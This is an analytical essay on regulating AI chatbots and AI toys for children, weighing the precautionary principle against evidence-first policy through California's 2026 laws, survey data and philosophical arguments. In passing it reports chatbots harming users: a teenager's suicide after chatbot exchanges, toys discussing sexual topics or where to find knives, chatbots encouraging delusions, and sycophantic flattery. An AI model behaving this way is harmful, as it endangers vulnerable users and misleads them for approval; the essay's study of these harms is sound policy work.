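# Precautionary and Evidence-First Approaches to Releasing AI Products to Children and Other Vulnerable People

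## The choice regulators face over AI products for children

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws about chatbots and children. One bans the sale of toys containing companion chatbots until 1 January 2031. The other, Adam's Law, lets companion chatbots talk to children if their companies assess the risks before release and later submit to outside audits. State senator Steve Padilla wrote both laws, and both respond to the worry that a chatbot that talks like a friend may harm children in ways nobody has yet measured. Until the ban ends, a company that meets the conditions of Adam's Law may offer a ten-year-old a chatbot in a phone app but may not sell a teddy bear containing the same chatbot.

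The toy ban is an example of the precautionary approach, in which a regulator restricts a product on plausible but unproven signs of serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, sets out the reasoning. Researchers had found AI toys that would discuss sexual topics or tell children where to find matches and knives. California's toy laws deal with choking and toxic substances, and a pause would give legislators time to write rules for conversation as well. Adam's Law leans towards the evidence-first approach, in which a product stays on the market until evidence of harm is strong enough to justify a restriction. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. The news organisation CalMatters reported that even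 OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, supported it.

Much of the disagreement between the two approaches is about who carries the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and loses if it is missing. For most consumer products the regulator or the injured family carries it, so a product stays on sale when studies are lacking, whereas the toy ban keeps it off the market. Who carries the burden matters a great deal for children's AI because so few studies exist. UNICEF's brief *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) calls the evidence sparse and "far outpaced by the rate of AI adoption".

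The second term is the evidence threshold, the strength of evidence at which a regulator or court changes its decision. The threshold matters when evidence is ambiguous, as in a survey of 5,500 American pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental-health charity. Pupils who turned to AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the foundation, cautioned that chatbots may make children worse, or children who already feel bad may seek chatbots out. A regulator with a low threshold could act on the association alone, while one with a high threshold would wait for a study that separates the two explanations, and children would go on using chatbots in the meantime.

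Either regulator can restrict a product that is safe or beneficial (a false alarm) or allow one that is harmful (a missed harm). For a given body of evidence, a lower threshold for restricting products means fewer missed harms and more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made the false-alarm case against the toy bill in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, arguing that a draft covering toys for anyone under 18 could cover tutoring tools with a playful design. The enacted text, available on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy as *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. The objection now applies to fewer products, but it still applies to some, since a talking plush animal that teaches spelling is still a toy.

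### The products and the children who use them

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions on almost any subject. *Open Problem* (Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen, 2026) points out that their makers designed them for a mostly adult public and added protections for minors later. OpenAI, for example, introduced parental controls almost three years after it launched ChatGPT, and began to predict users' ages only at the start of 2026.

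A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with the user over time. Some companies offer only companion chatbots. The policy analyst Olunrewaju observes in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that people also use general chatbots, and the bots inside social media apps, for company and emotional support. California defines companion chatbots by what a system can do, regardless of what its maker calls it, so the definition can cover a general chatbot. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

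AI toys bring similar technology to much younger children. CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* (2026) likens it to the technology behind ChatGPT. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *AI，正在替你“养”孩子* (2026) ("AI is 'raising' your child for you"), describes a plush toy that calls a four- or five-year-old by name, remembers yesterday's conversation and asks whether kindergarten was fun today. Chinese makers advertise such toys to parents as screen-free education, but the toys mainly offer companionship. Huxiu puts the Chinese market at 29 billion yuan in 2025 (about four billion US dollars), with annual growth above 50%. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) finds that AI toys often break the rule that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy, an objection that applies even when a toy's answers are safe.

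AI tutors show the clearest promise. Khanmigo, a learning assistant from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, has limits designed for children. Few children seem to prefer such tools. Hallitschke and colleagues cite survey results in which 38% of children who use AI had tried an AI learning tool, and only 4% named an educational or school platform as the one they used most. Yet 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). Much of the tutoring therefore happens on general chatbots, where the same product may help a child with both fractions and a broken friendship. This makes it harder for regulators to restrict companions while leaving tutors alone.

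The newest American usage figures come from Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (27 October 2026). The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online. In its nationally representative survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, 36% of nine-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds. Among teenagers, 47% used AI at least once a week, compared with 26% of children aged 9 to 12. In both age groups, those who had used it the day before had spent about an hour with it.

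Other surveys give higher numbers. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children, reports that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds use chatbots, compared with nearly half in the October survey. It also reports that 24% of all children use some form of AI every day. The JED Foundation puts chatbot use among pupils aged 9 to 17 at 90%. Differences in wording and sampling probably account for most of the variation (some of the October questions concerned free time only), and the true level is very uncertain. In all three surveys, use is common well before 13, the minimum age on most of the popular services.

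The use of AI for companionship is harder to measure. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by California's school boards association, adds that 13% used one daily. Yet Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey in autumn 2025, found that only 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation. The surveys almost certainly measured different behaviours. The March 2026 survey asked a more specific question and found that 37% of the children who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That may be the most useful figure for a regulator, because the new laws are about this kind of conversation.

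Elsewhere, use varies by country. The research network EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries and found that around two-thirds regularly use AI tools. In the ten low- and middle-income countries that UNICEF studied, between 18% and 50% of internet-using children aged 12 to 17 had ever used AI, though the interviews ended in early 2025 and use has probably grown since. A Chinese survey of 8,563 pupils found that over 60% had used AI, and that primary-school children were the most likely to chat with it or confide in it. None of the American or European surveys includes children under nine, so they miss most of the age group that companies market AI toys to.

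### Why children count as a special case

Regulators often treat children as a vulnerable population, meaning people who are less able than the typical adult to recognise, avoid or recover from a product's harms. For AI products, the first reason is developmental. Young children do not firmly distinguish the real from the pretend, and they easily form one-sided attachments, as they do with imaginary friends. Hallitschke and colleagues argue that a chatbot that answers personally strengthens the child's impression that someone is there. Children also tend to treat computers as authorities and to mistake a confident tone for a correct answer. In the March 2026 survey, only 35% of children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. The surveyors asked only children this question, so we do not know how much better adults would do.

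Consent is also a problem. An adult who confides in a chatbot has at least agreed to use it, with some idea of what the company gets in return. According to Olunrewaju, most services accept users from age 13 and rely mainly on the age users enter at sign-up. A nine-year-old who enters a false birth date has not given consent that a court or parent would respect.

Children depend on their parents to choose products and notice trouble, but many parents know less about AI than their children do. Across UNICEF's ten countries, an average of 38% of children had used AI, compared with 12% of parents and caregivers. Common Sense Media found that 44% of American children had never talked with a parent about using AI safely. Among children who thought a chatbot had shown them something inappropriate for their age, a third told a trusted adult. Leaving the matter to families therefore relies on supervision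 that many do not provide.

If daily conversation with an agreeable chatbot changes how a child learns to handle boredom or an argument with a friend, the effect may not become visible until adolescence or later. A child who was nine when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is now about thirteen, so nobody has yet observed an entire childhood spent with chatbots. The Eastleigh Voice's *UNICEF cautions that children are adopting AI three times faster than adults* includes the agency's statement that children "will live with the consequences the longest".

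Precaution can also harm children. If regulators hold back a product that turns out to be safe, a child may lose a good tutor in the years when it would have helped most, so vulnerability does not necessarily favour precaution. UNICEF warns that parents who limit online activity to protect children may also hold back their digital skills. Mariya Stoilova, a co-author of EU Kids Online's *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (2026), reports that children are asking for guidance and safeguards, not bans. Vulnerability does, however, weaken the usual argument for leaving adults alone, which is that they can judge the risk for themselves.

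That argument is also weak for some adults. People in a mental-health crisis are the clearest case, and CalMatters notes growing concern about "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seems to encourage a user's delusions. Similar questions arise for people with dementia or an intellectual disability. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots. Regulators can write a fixed age limit into law, even though people can easily lie about their age. A crisis is harder to legislate for because it can begin and end within a week, and the person in it may not recognise it. California requires companies to maintain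 a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for every user, but its limits on chatting time protect only under-18s.

### Four settings on one scale

Neither Californian law is purely precautionary or purely evidence-first. The ban on toys with chatbots ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has proved them safe, while a fully precautionary rule would keep them off the market until someone had. Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) makes a company write down its evidence before release, which a fully evidence-first rule would not require. It seems better to think of the two approaches as the ends of a scale. A rule's place on it depends on four things: who must prove something, how strong the proof must be, when it is due, and what happens to the product in the meantime.

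| Setting | Toy moratorium | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who proves | Nobody; a maker cannot lift the ban with good test results | The company, and later an outside auditor |
| How strongly | The law sets no standard | A written risk assessment, plus measures that reasonably reduce the risks it identifies; no pass mark |
| By when | The ban lapses on 1 January 2031 | Before release, from 1 July 2027; first audits of large companies' existing chatbots by 1 January 2029 |
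| Meanwhile | No sales in California | Children may use the chatbot, by default for at most two hours a day |

Each setting can vary independently, so the labels can be misleading. A legislature can put the burden on the maker and still be lenient if the maker can meet it with a short document of its own, or leave the burden on the regulator and still be fairly strict if tight limits apply during the investigation. For slow harms, the last setting, the interim rule, may matter more than the other three combined. If the decisive study takes five years, a child who is eight when it begins will live under the interim rule until age thirteen.

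The deadline is worth little unless somebody gathers evidence before it arrives. The Reason Foundation complains that the toy ban postpones the safety question without answering it. The act's text supports this complaint, since it requires no research and assigns nobody to report back before 2031. With the toys off sale in California, much of the evidence on how they affect children will have to come from places that still allow them.

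## The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary approach comes from environmental law, where lawyers usually call it the precautionary principle. In the mid-1970s, West Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports that at least fourteen international documents contained some version of the principle by the early 2000s. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is among the principle's best-known critics.

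Versions of the precautionary principle differ so much that a reasonable person can accept one and reject another. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), divides each version into three parts. The harm condition sets how bad the possible harm must be, and the knowledge condition sets how plausible it must be. The remedy is what the regulator should do when both conditions are met.

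Three documents show the range of versions of the precautionary principle. Governments adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* at a United Nations conference in 1992, and its Principle 15 deals with precaution. Scientists, officials, lawyers and campaigners wrote the *Wingspread Statement* at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how the European Union would apply the principle.

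| Part | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Wingspread Statement | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment | Dangerous effects on health or the environment that may breach the EU's chosen level of protection |
| Knowledge condition | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established | Inconclusive evidence, plus reasonable grounds for concern |
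| Remedy | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautions; the activity's proponent carries the burden of proof | Proportionate measures, chosen after weighing the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and reviewed as the science develops |

Principle 15 is a weak version of the precautionary principle because it only rules out lack of certainty as an excuse for not acting. Suppose it covered toys as well as the environment, and a minister suspected that talking toys slow young children's speech development. She could cite it against a manufacturer who insisted on certainty before any restriction, but it would not require her to restrict the toys or the manufacturer to study them. Sunstein accepts weak versions as truisms, useful mainly against companies that demand unambiguous evidence of harm.

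The Wingspread version is strong because it drops the requirement that the harm be serious, makes precaution a duty, and moves the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead. As Sunstein notes, how much this demands depends on what that person has to show. A toymaker could easily show that a teddy bear passed a test for sexual content, but could not show that the bear will never leave a child lonelier.

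The Commission's version lies between these two. The food-science newsletter IFT Daily News (2000) reported that a preliminary scientific evaluation must first find grounds for concern. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, the burden of proof usually falls on European consumers, who must show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities acting under the principle may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but they must decide this case by case.

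Remedies also vary in strength. Sunstein borrows a list of four versions from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart:

- **Non-preclusion:** scientific uncertainty does not rule out regulation.
- **Margin of safety:** regulators limit an activity to below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. If studies linked trouble to three hours a day with a chatbot, the limit might be one hour.
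- **Best available technology:** companies must use the best safeguards that exist, unless they show that their product poses no appreciable risk.
- **Prohibition:** companies may not go ahead at all, unless they show that their product poses no appreciable risk.

The last two ask the same party for the same proof and differ only in the interim rule.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Many critics object that such a rule would be ruinously expensive, but Sunstein's objection is logical. If a plausible risk is enough to forbid a course of action, the principle forbids leaving a hazardous product alone. But restricting the product usually carries some plausible risk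 too, so the principle also forbids the restriction and every half-measure. He concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all".

The argument depends on restrictions creating risks of their own, and Sunstein gives two reasons why they usually do. First, people lose what he calls opportunity benefits. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients who need them. Second, restrictions create substitute risks. When the US government considered cutting the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that treatment costs had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers dug wells in areas where natural arsenic could exceed 700 parts per billion.

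A country considering a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s might have a fifteen-year-old with no close friends who talks to one most evenings. The chatbot could deepen the teenager's withdrawal from other people or respond badly to talk of suicide. Both risks are plausible and serious, so a strong version of the precautionary principle requires the ban. But the ban would end, perhaps overnight, the only conversations in which the teenager confides, and that could also end very badly. The teenager might also move to an unregulated service with no crisis protocol. A strong version forbids creating these risks too, so it both requires and forbids the ban and doesn't help the minister decide.

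I think the objection succeeds in this case, but it is much weaker for other children. A four-year-old who has never owned a talking bear does not lose a confidant when a legislature bans the toys. The child may miss some language practice, but predicting serious harm from that requires a long chain of guesses. Sunstein's objection is therefore strongest against taking a product away from people who already rely on it.

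Sunstein argues that many people find the principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. People feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and vivid dangers come to mind more easily than statistical ones. For example, a teenager's suicide after months of chatbot messages, which leaves a name and a grieving family, is easier to picture than a suicide that a chatbot prevented, since nobody can name the teenager who was saved.

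The European Environment Agency, an EU body, describes the opposite blind spot in the foreword to *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It argues that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign to somebody, whereas the costs of failing to act are vaguer, more scattered and later. Sunstein's account seems right about harms like a suicide that makes the news, and the agency's about harms like a slow decline in how well children cope with disagreement, which would be far harder to see than a toymaker's lost sales.

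### Replies to the objection

Noah Sachs, a legal scholar who defends the strong version, replies that Sunstein has misdescribed it. He argues that the principle allows trade-offs and does not require society to eliminate all risk. Its main purpose, in his view, is to make companies research and justify their products' risks before anyone gets hurt. This is a good argument about who should pay for the studies, but it is less useful in the case of the isolated teenager, because somebody still has to decide whether the chatbot stays available during the research.

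The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a rule for that decision in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, a rule under which the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin gives an answer even when every option is risky, unless the worst outcomes tie.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, would be too cautious if applied everywhere. It would forbid crossing a road to collect a prize, for example, because the person crossing might be killed. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet certain conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject have outcomes that they could not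 accept. Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes count, which excludes far-fetched catastrophes on either side.

In one of Sunstein's examples, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is $19.80. Someone following maximin would also accept the $20 loss. But the conditions for Gardiner's principle are not met, because everyone knows the odds and can calculate the expected losses.

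A talking bear for a four-year-old comes closer to meeting the conditions. Nobody can put a reliable probability on lasting harm to a child's social development, and many parents would probably not much regret giving up the extra fun of a bear that answers. If lasting harm is a realistic possibility and parents would find it unacceptable, Gardiner's principle favours keeping the bear off the market. Both points are open to dispute, but the debate should focus on them.

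For the isolated teenager, two of the conditions for applying Gardiner's principle fail or nearly fail. The gains matter a great deal, since the teenager lacks company. The worst realistic outcome may also be a death whether the chatbot is released or withheld, because the chatbot might encourage one death or prevent another. The principle then gives no guidance. It avoids Sunstein's paradox partly by covering fewer cases, and it will often leave out hard cases about mental health.

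Maximin is also sensitive to how a regulator frames the worst case. The worst outcomes of a ban and of no ban may be equally bad for a single child, but for a whole country, the worst outcome of no ban might be a generation that finds friendship harder, and a ban may have no outcome as bad. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures people's intuitions about the central cases. It proposes a collection of separate precautionary practices, drawn from navigation, and rejects ranking versions of the principle from weak to strong.

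Steel's solution covers more cases. He lets regulators build different versions of the principle for different contexts, provided that each is proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A consistent version does not recommend a precaution that it would also recommend against, so the regulator has to test the remedy against the harm and knowledge conditions that triggered it. Efficiency means that the regulator should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

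Suppose that the regulator in the teenager's country sets the knowledge condition at a credible mechanism supported by at least one sound study of adolescents. There are four possibilities:

| Evidence that the chatbot does serious harm | Evidence that a ban does serious harm | What consistency implies |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the condition | Does not meet it | A ban is permissible, unless a cheaper precaution would do |
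| Meets the condition | Meets it | A ban is ruled out, and the regulator must look for another precaution |
| Does not meet it | Meets it | No case for restricting the chatbot |
| Does not meet it | Does not meet it | Nothing triggers the principle |

The second row is the case that troubled Sunstein, but here it no longer paralyses the regulator. The regulator could keep the chatbot available with a daily limit and a handover to a human counsellor in a crisis, or close it to new users while existing ones move to other support. Either option would have to pass the same test. Sunstein's examples paralyse the regulator because he sets the knowledge condition so low that almost any feared side effect meets it. A higher condition excludes speculative harms from both sides.

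A higher knowledge condition also takes longer to meet. Steel guards against endless delay by requiring that no acceptable decision rule let scientific uncertainty prevent action against serious threats. Regulators would still have a good deal of discretion. A minister who wanted to ban a chatbot could choose a knowledge condition that the evidence of the chatbot's harms just met and the evidence of the ban's harms just missed. Setting the condition before looking at the evidence would make this harder. How high to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and on the option value of waiting, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

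A dispute over bacon shows that a precaution can be consistent and fairly cheap. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, and no substitute had all the same benefits. Regulators decided against a ban. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and add an ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the compounds. Hansen, Krauss and Tickner (2008) conclude in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* that such conflicts between risks are not a reasonable argument against precaution, since any sound process would look for ways to reduce both. That is fair when a product can be redesigned, but it is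 less clear that a company can redesign a companion chatbot to comfort a lonely teenager without also encouraging dependence.

### The record of early warnings

Philosophers can show that a precautionary rule is coherent, but whether following it would do more good than harm is partly a historical question. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume describes fourteen hazards that prompted early warnings. Reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, and a clear and credible warning about asbestos dates from 1898. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not issue a rule banning most asbestos products until 1989.

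All fourteen cases are missed harms, which limits what can be concluded from them. The editors chose hazards that turned out to be real, so the warnings look wise in retrospect. In 1898, nobody could have known that the asbestos warning would prove correct. Judging a policy of heeding early warnings also requires knowing how many proved wrong. The editors did invite industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable examples emerged.

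The agency's second volume acknowledged this gap and included a review of alleged false alarms. In it, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. Most came from just four works, whose authors included prominent critics of health scares. A case counted as confirmed only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. A tally of their full list gives these totals:

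| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics overlooked other hazards | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution created a competing risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. Responding to an earlier version of their review, Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count but objects that the criteria label many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. He argues that a reviewer using such criteria would find few false alarms even if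 there were many. The review's list of real risks gives him some support. Few scientists would dispute the inclusion of global warming or second-hand smoke, but many would dispute that of the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently but stand by their main finding.

Even by the review's own categories, four is the minimum number of cases that were regulated and harmless. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out the same way, the total would rise to 36 of the 88, or from 5% to 41%. Settling them is difficult because "high confidence" in safety is hard to reach. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. They also noted that nobody had yet completed a study of mobile phone use by children and adolescents.

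The definition also leaves out some harmful alarms. British parents vaccinated fewer children after a small 1998 study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the case does not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but it means the result does not measure all the harm that misplaced fear can do.

The larger problem is that neither collection was a fair sample. The 2001 volume gathered known disasters, and the 2013 review gathered accusations, mostly from people who opposed the regulations in question. Neither can be used to estimate what share of precautionary restrictions prove needless. That would require listing restrictions when regulators impose them and following every one to its outcome. The review does show that critics of precaution have often cited bad examples.

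The four confirmed cases are still instructive, though two were not product restrictions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it feared the return of a crop disease, which came back less severely than expected. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at a New Jersey army base and killed one, President Gerald Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. Forty million people received the vaccine, but no epidemic followed. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was several times more common among vaccinated people.

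The case is a good illustration of Sunstein's point that precautions can carry risks of their own. One expert adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Some officials thought that distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly debated the idea. Under Steel's efficiency requirement, it would at least have had to do so.

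The other two cases are closer to a restriction on an AI product. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats, but left it on sale. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to humans. According to Hansen and Tickner, American regulators grew concerned about food irradiation, which kills bacteria, in the late 1960s and approved no new uses for about twenty years. That delay fits poorly with their suggestion that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, and a pause that long would last longer than a child's entire childhood.

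Hansen and Tickner think the false alarm over food irradiation did consumers little harm, because better hygiene in food production could achieve the same result. If that is right, the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what people can use instead. A preschooler denied a talking bear still has other toys and, usually, adults to talk to, but an isolated teenager who loses a chatbot may have nobody, unless the government that imposes the ban also pays for a counsellor.

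## The evidence-first approach and its critics

Supporters of the evidence-first approach to AI often call it "evidence-based policy". The phrase covers three separate claims: that evidence should inform policy, that regulators should not restrict a product until the evidence against it meets a set standard of proof, and that regulators should wait for more research. A person can accept one without the others. For example, a minister who believes in a set standard of proof could ban a chatbot if she thought existing studies met it. Someone who only asks for more research does not have to say how much would be enough.

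Hardly anyone disputes that evidence should inform policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call evidence "of irreplaceable value", but they criticize the evidence-first approach for demanding too much of it before regulators may act.

Seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most capable AI models. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but they defined neither phrase. A ban on companion chatbots for under-18s would surely count as highly committal, and a duty to report incidents probably would not. Casper and colleagues quote a similar demand from Martin Casado,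 a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants regulators to understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what older technology already poses, before they depart from existing rules. For a lonely teenager's chatbot, the comparison might be with the search engine or social media app the teenager would otherwise use.

A writer for the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argued that Congress should learn from the first lawsuits over chatbots and children before legislating, because nobody could tell whether existing law was adequate until those cases finished. Waiting for lawsuits at least has an end point, which an open-ended call for research may lack.

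### The case for a high bar

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer makes one of the fullest arguments for a high standard of proof. He thinks inventors should by default be free to try new technologies without official permission, and that anyone who wants to stop them must bring "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". His main reason is that societies learn by trial and error. He adds that rules designed to prevent the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones, and that people usually adapt to a new technology by developing new habits and norms.

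Thierer allows exceptions, such as restrictions on uranium and bazookas. Precaution might make sense, he writes, when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts threatens tangible and irreversible harm. But a gradual loss of practice at making friends is intangible and distant, and Thierer says precaution generally doesn't make sense for harms with those features. Under his test, a product would therefore stay on sale in most cases where harm takes years to measure. The test also conflicts with Stephen Gardiner's principle, which reserves precaution for cases where nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm.

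The argument from trial and error is weaker for children than for adults. A country may learn a good deal from a product that harms one generation of eight-year-olds, but too late to help them. Thierer answers that families can take precautions that governments should not impose. *False GUARD* (2026), a father's article in the Washington Examiner, takes the same view. He lets his children use chatbots only alongside him, but he opposes the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors. His supervision works for his own children, but this approach does little for the many children whose parents never talk with them about using AI safely.

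Thierer wants regulators to justify any precautionary rule with a cost-benefit analysis, which lists everything the rule would gain and lose, in money where possible. Suppose a companion app is worth $20 a year to each of a million children, and critics fear it will do $5,000 worth of lasting harm to 1% of them. If the critics are right, the app does $50 million of harm for $20 million of benefit, so a ban is worthwhile if the chance that they are right is above 40%. With this calculation, the two sides at least know which estimates to debate. For slow harms, though, nobody can supply the probability or the dollar value of the harm, and an analyst who leaves out whatever nobody has measured is in effect valuing it at zero.

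In an earlier article, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) acknowledged that conjectural harms make credible cost-benefit analysis "virtually impossible". He took this as a reason to insist on evidence of concrete harm. Someone more worried about overlooking harms could conclude that cost-benefit analysis alone is not enough.

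That article is also a source for the argument from past alarms. A technopanic, in Thierer's sense, is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new medium or technology, especially when young people use it. Dime novels, comic books, films, music and video games all provoked one. He examines the claim that violent media make children violent and raises four objections:

- A correlation between watching violence and committing it does not show that one causes the other.
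- A violent child's family or mental state may explain the behaviour.
- Children react differently to the same material.
- Even if some children are affected, parents and teachers have milder remedies than a ban.

All four apply to chatbots, and the first applies directly to the JED Foundation's survey of pupils in distress.

However, the list of past panics is as selective as the European Environment Agency's collection of early warnings, because people stop calling an alarm a panic once it proves correct. The panic over comic books is a good reason to check causal claims about chatbots carefully, but it doesn't show how likely those claims are to be true.

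### ITIF's advice on children's chatbots

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, applied this thinking to children in August 2026. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, by the policy analyst Alex Ambrose, responds to nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and several federal ones. It lists ten things legislators should do and eight they should avoid.

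| Do | Don't |
|---|---|
| Create an opt-in device setting that tells apps the user is a child | Require age checks for all users |
| Encourage parental controls | Restrict content |
| Encourage digital literacy | Describe chatbot use as "addiction" |
| Require labels on paid content | Rely on warning labels |
| Write clear definitions, with exemptions | Ban targeted advertising |
| Set standards for AI that offers licensed professional services | Ban chatbots for all minors |
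| Address children's conversations about suicide | Blame sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |
| Discourage misuse of characters popular with children | Set time limits by law |
| Fund more research | |
| Encourage industry self-regulation | |

ITIF accepts that recent child suicides show a clear need for regulation, and it supports rules requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. It also praises a Utah law on mental-health chatbots, which calls for testing to show that a chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. That puts much of the burden of proof on the maker, as a precautionary regulator would. ITIF seems to require less evidence when the documented harm is worse, which is sensible.

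Only two of the eight items in the "don't" column depend mainly on missing evidence of harm. ITIF says research does not support calling chatbot use an addiction, and that time limits rest on the same mistaken idea. Most of its other objections are to the remedies. It argues that age checks threaten adults' privacy, that users ignore warning labels, and that bans may violate First Amendment protections for speech. Better studies of chatbots' effects on children would not answer these objections, because an age check would still intrude on privacy even if the chatbot were dangerous.

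ITIF's main argument against bans is that they would cut children off from support available at any hour. It reports that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans and that one in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental-health advice. These figures show that many people need help and that some seek it from chatbots, but not that the chatbots help them. ITIF calls the effects under-researched. It asks for strong evidence of harm while accepting the benefits largely because they are plausible, and it cites no study showing that its preferred parental controls reduce harm. Daniel Steel's consistency test holds the harms of a product and the harms of restricting it to the same standard. The test would count equally against ITIF's approach and against a regulator who accepted every feared harm and demanded proof of every benefit.

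ITIF's argument about sycophancy is the weakest in its report. ITIF cites a study in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that removing the flattery would remove what attracts users. But the finding could equally support a restriction, since it suggests that users cannot be relied on to avoid a harmful feature. ITIF adds that only 9% of the answers given by Anthropic's chatbot are sycophantic, but a figure for one company's general chatbot is little evidence about apps designed for companionship.

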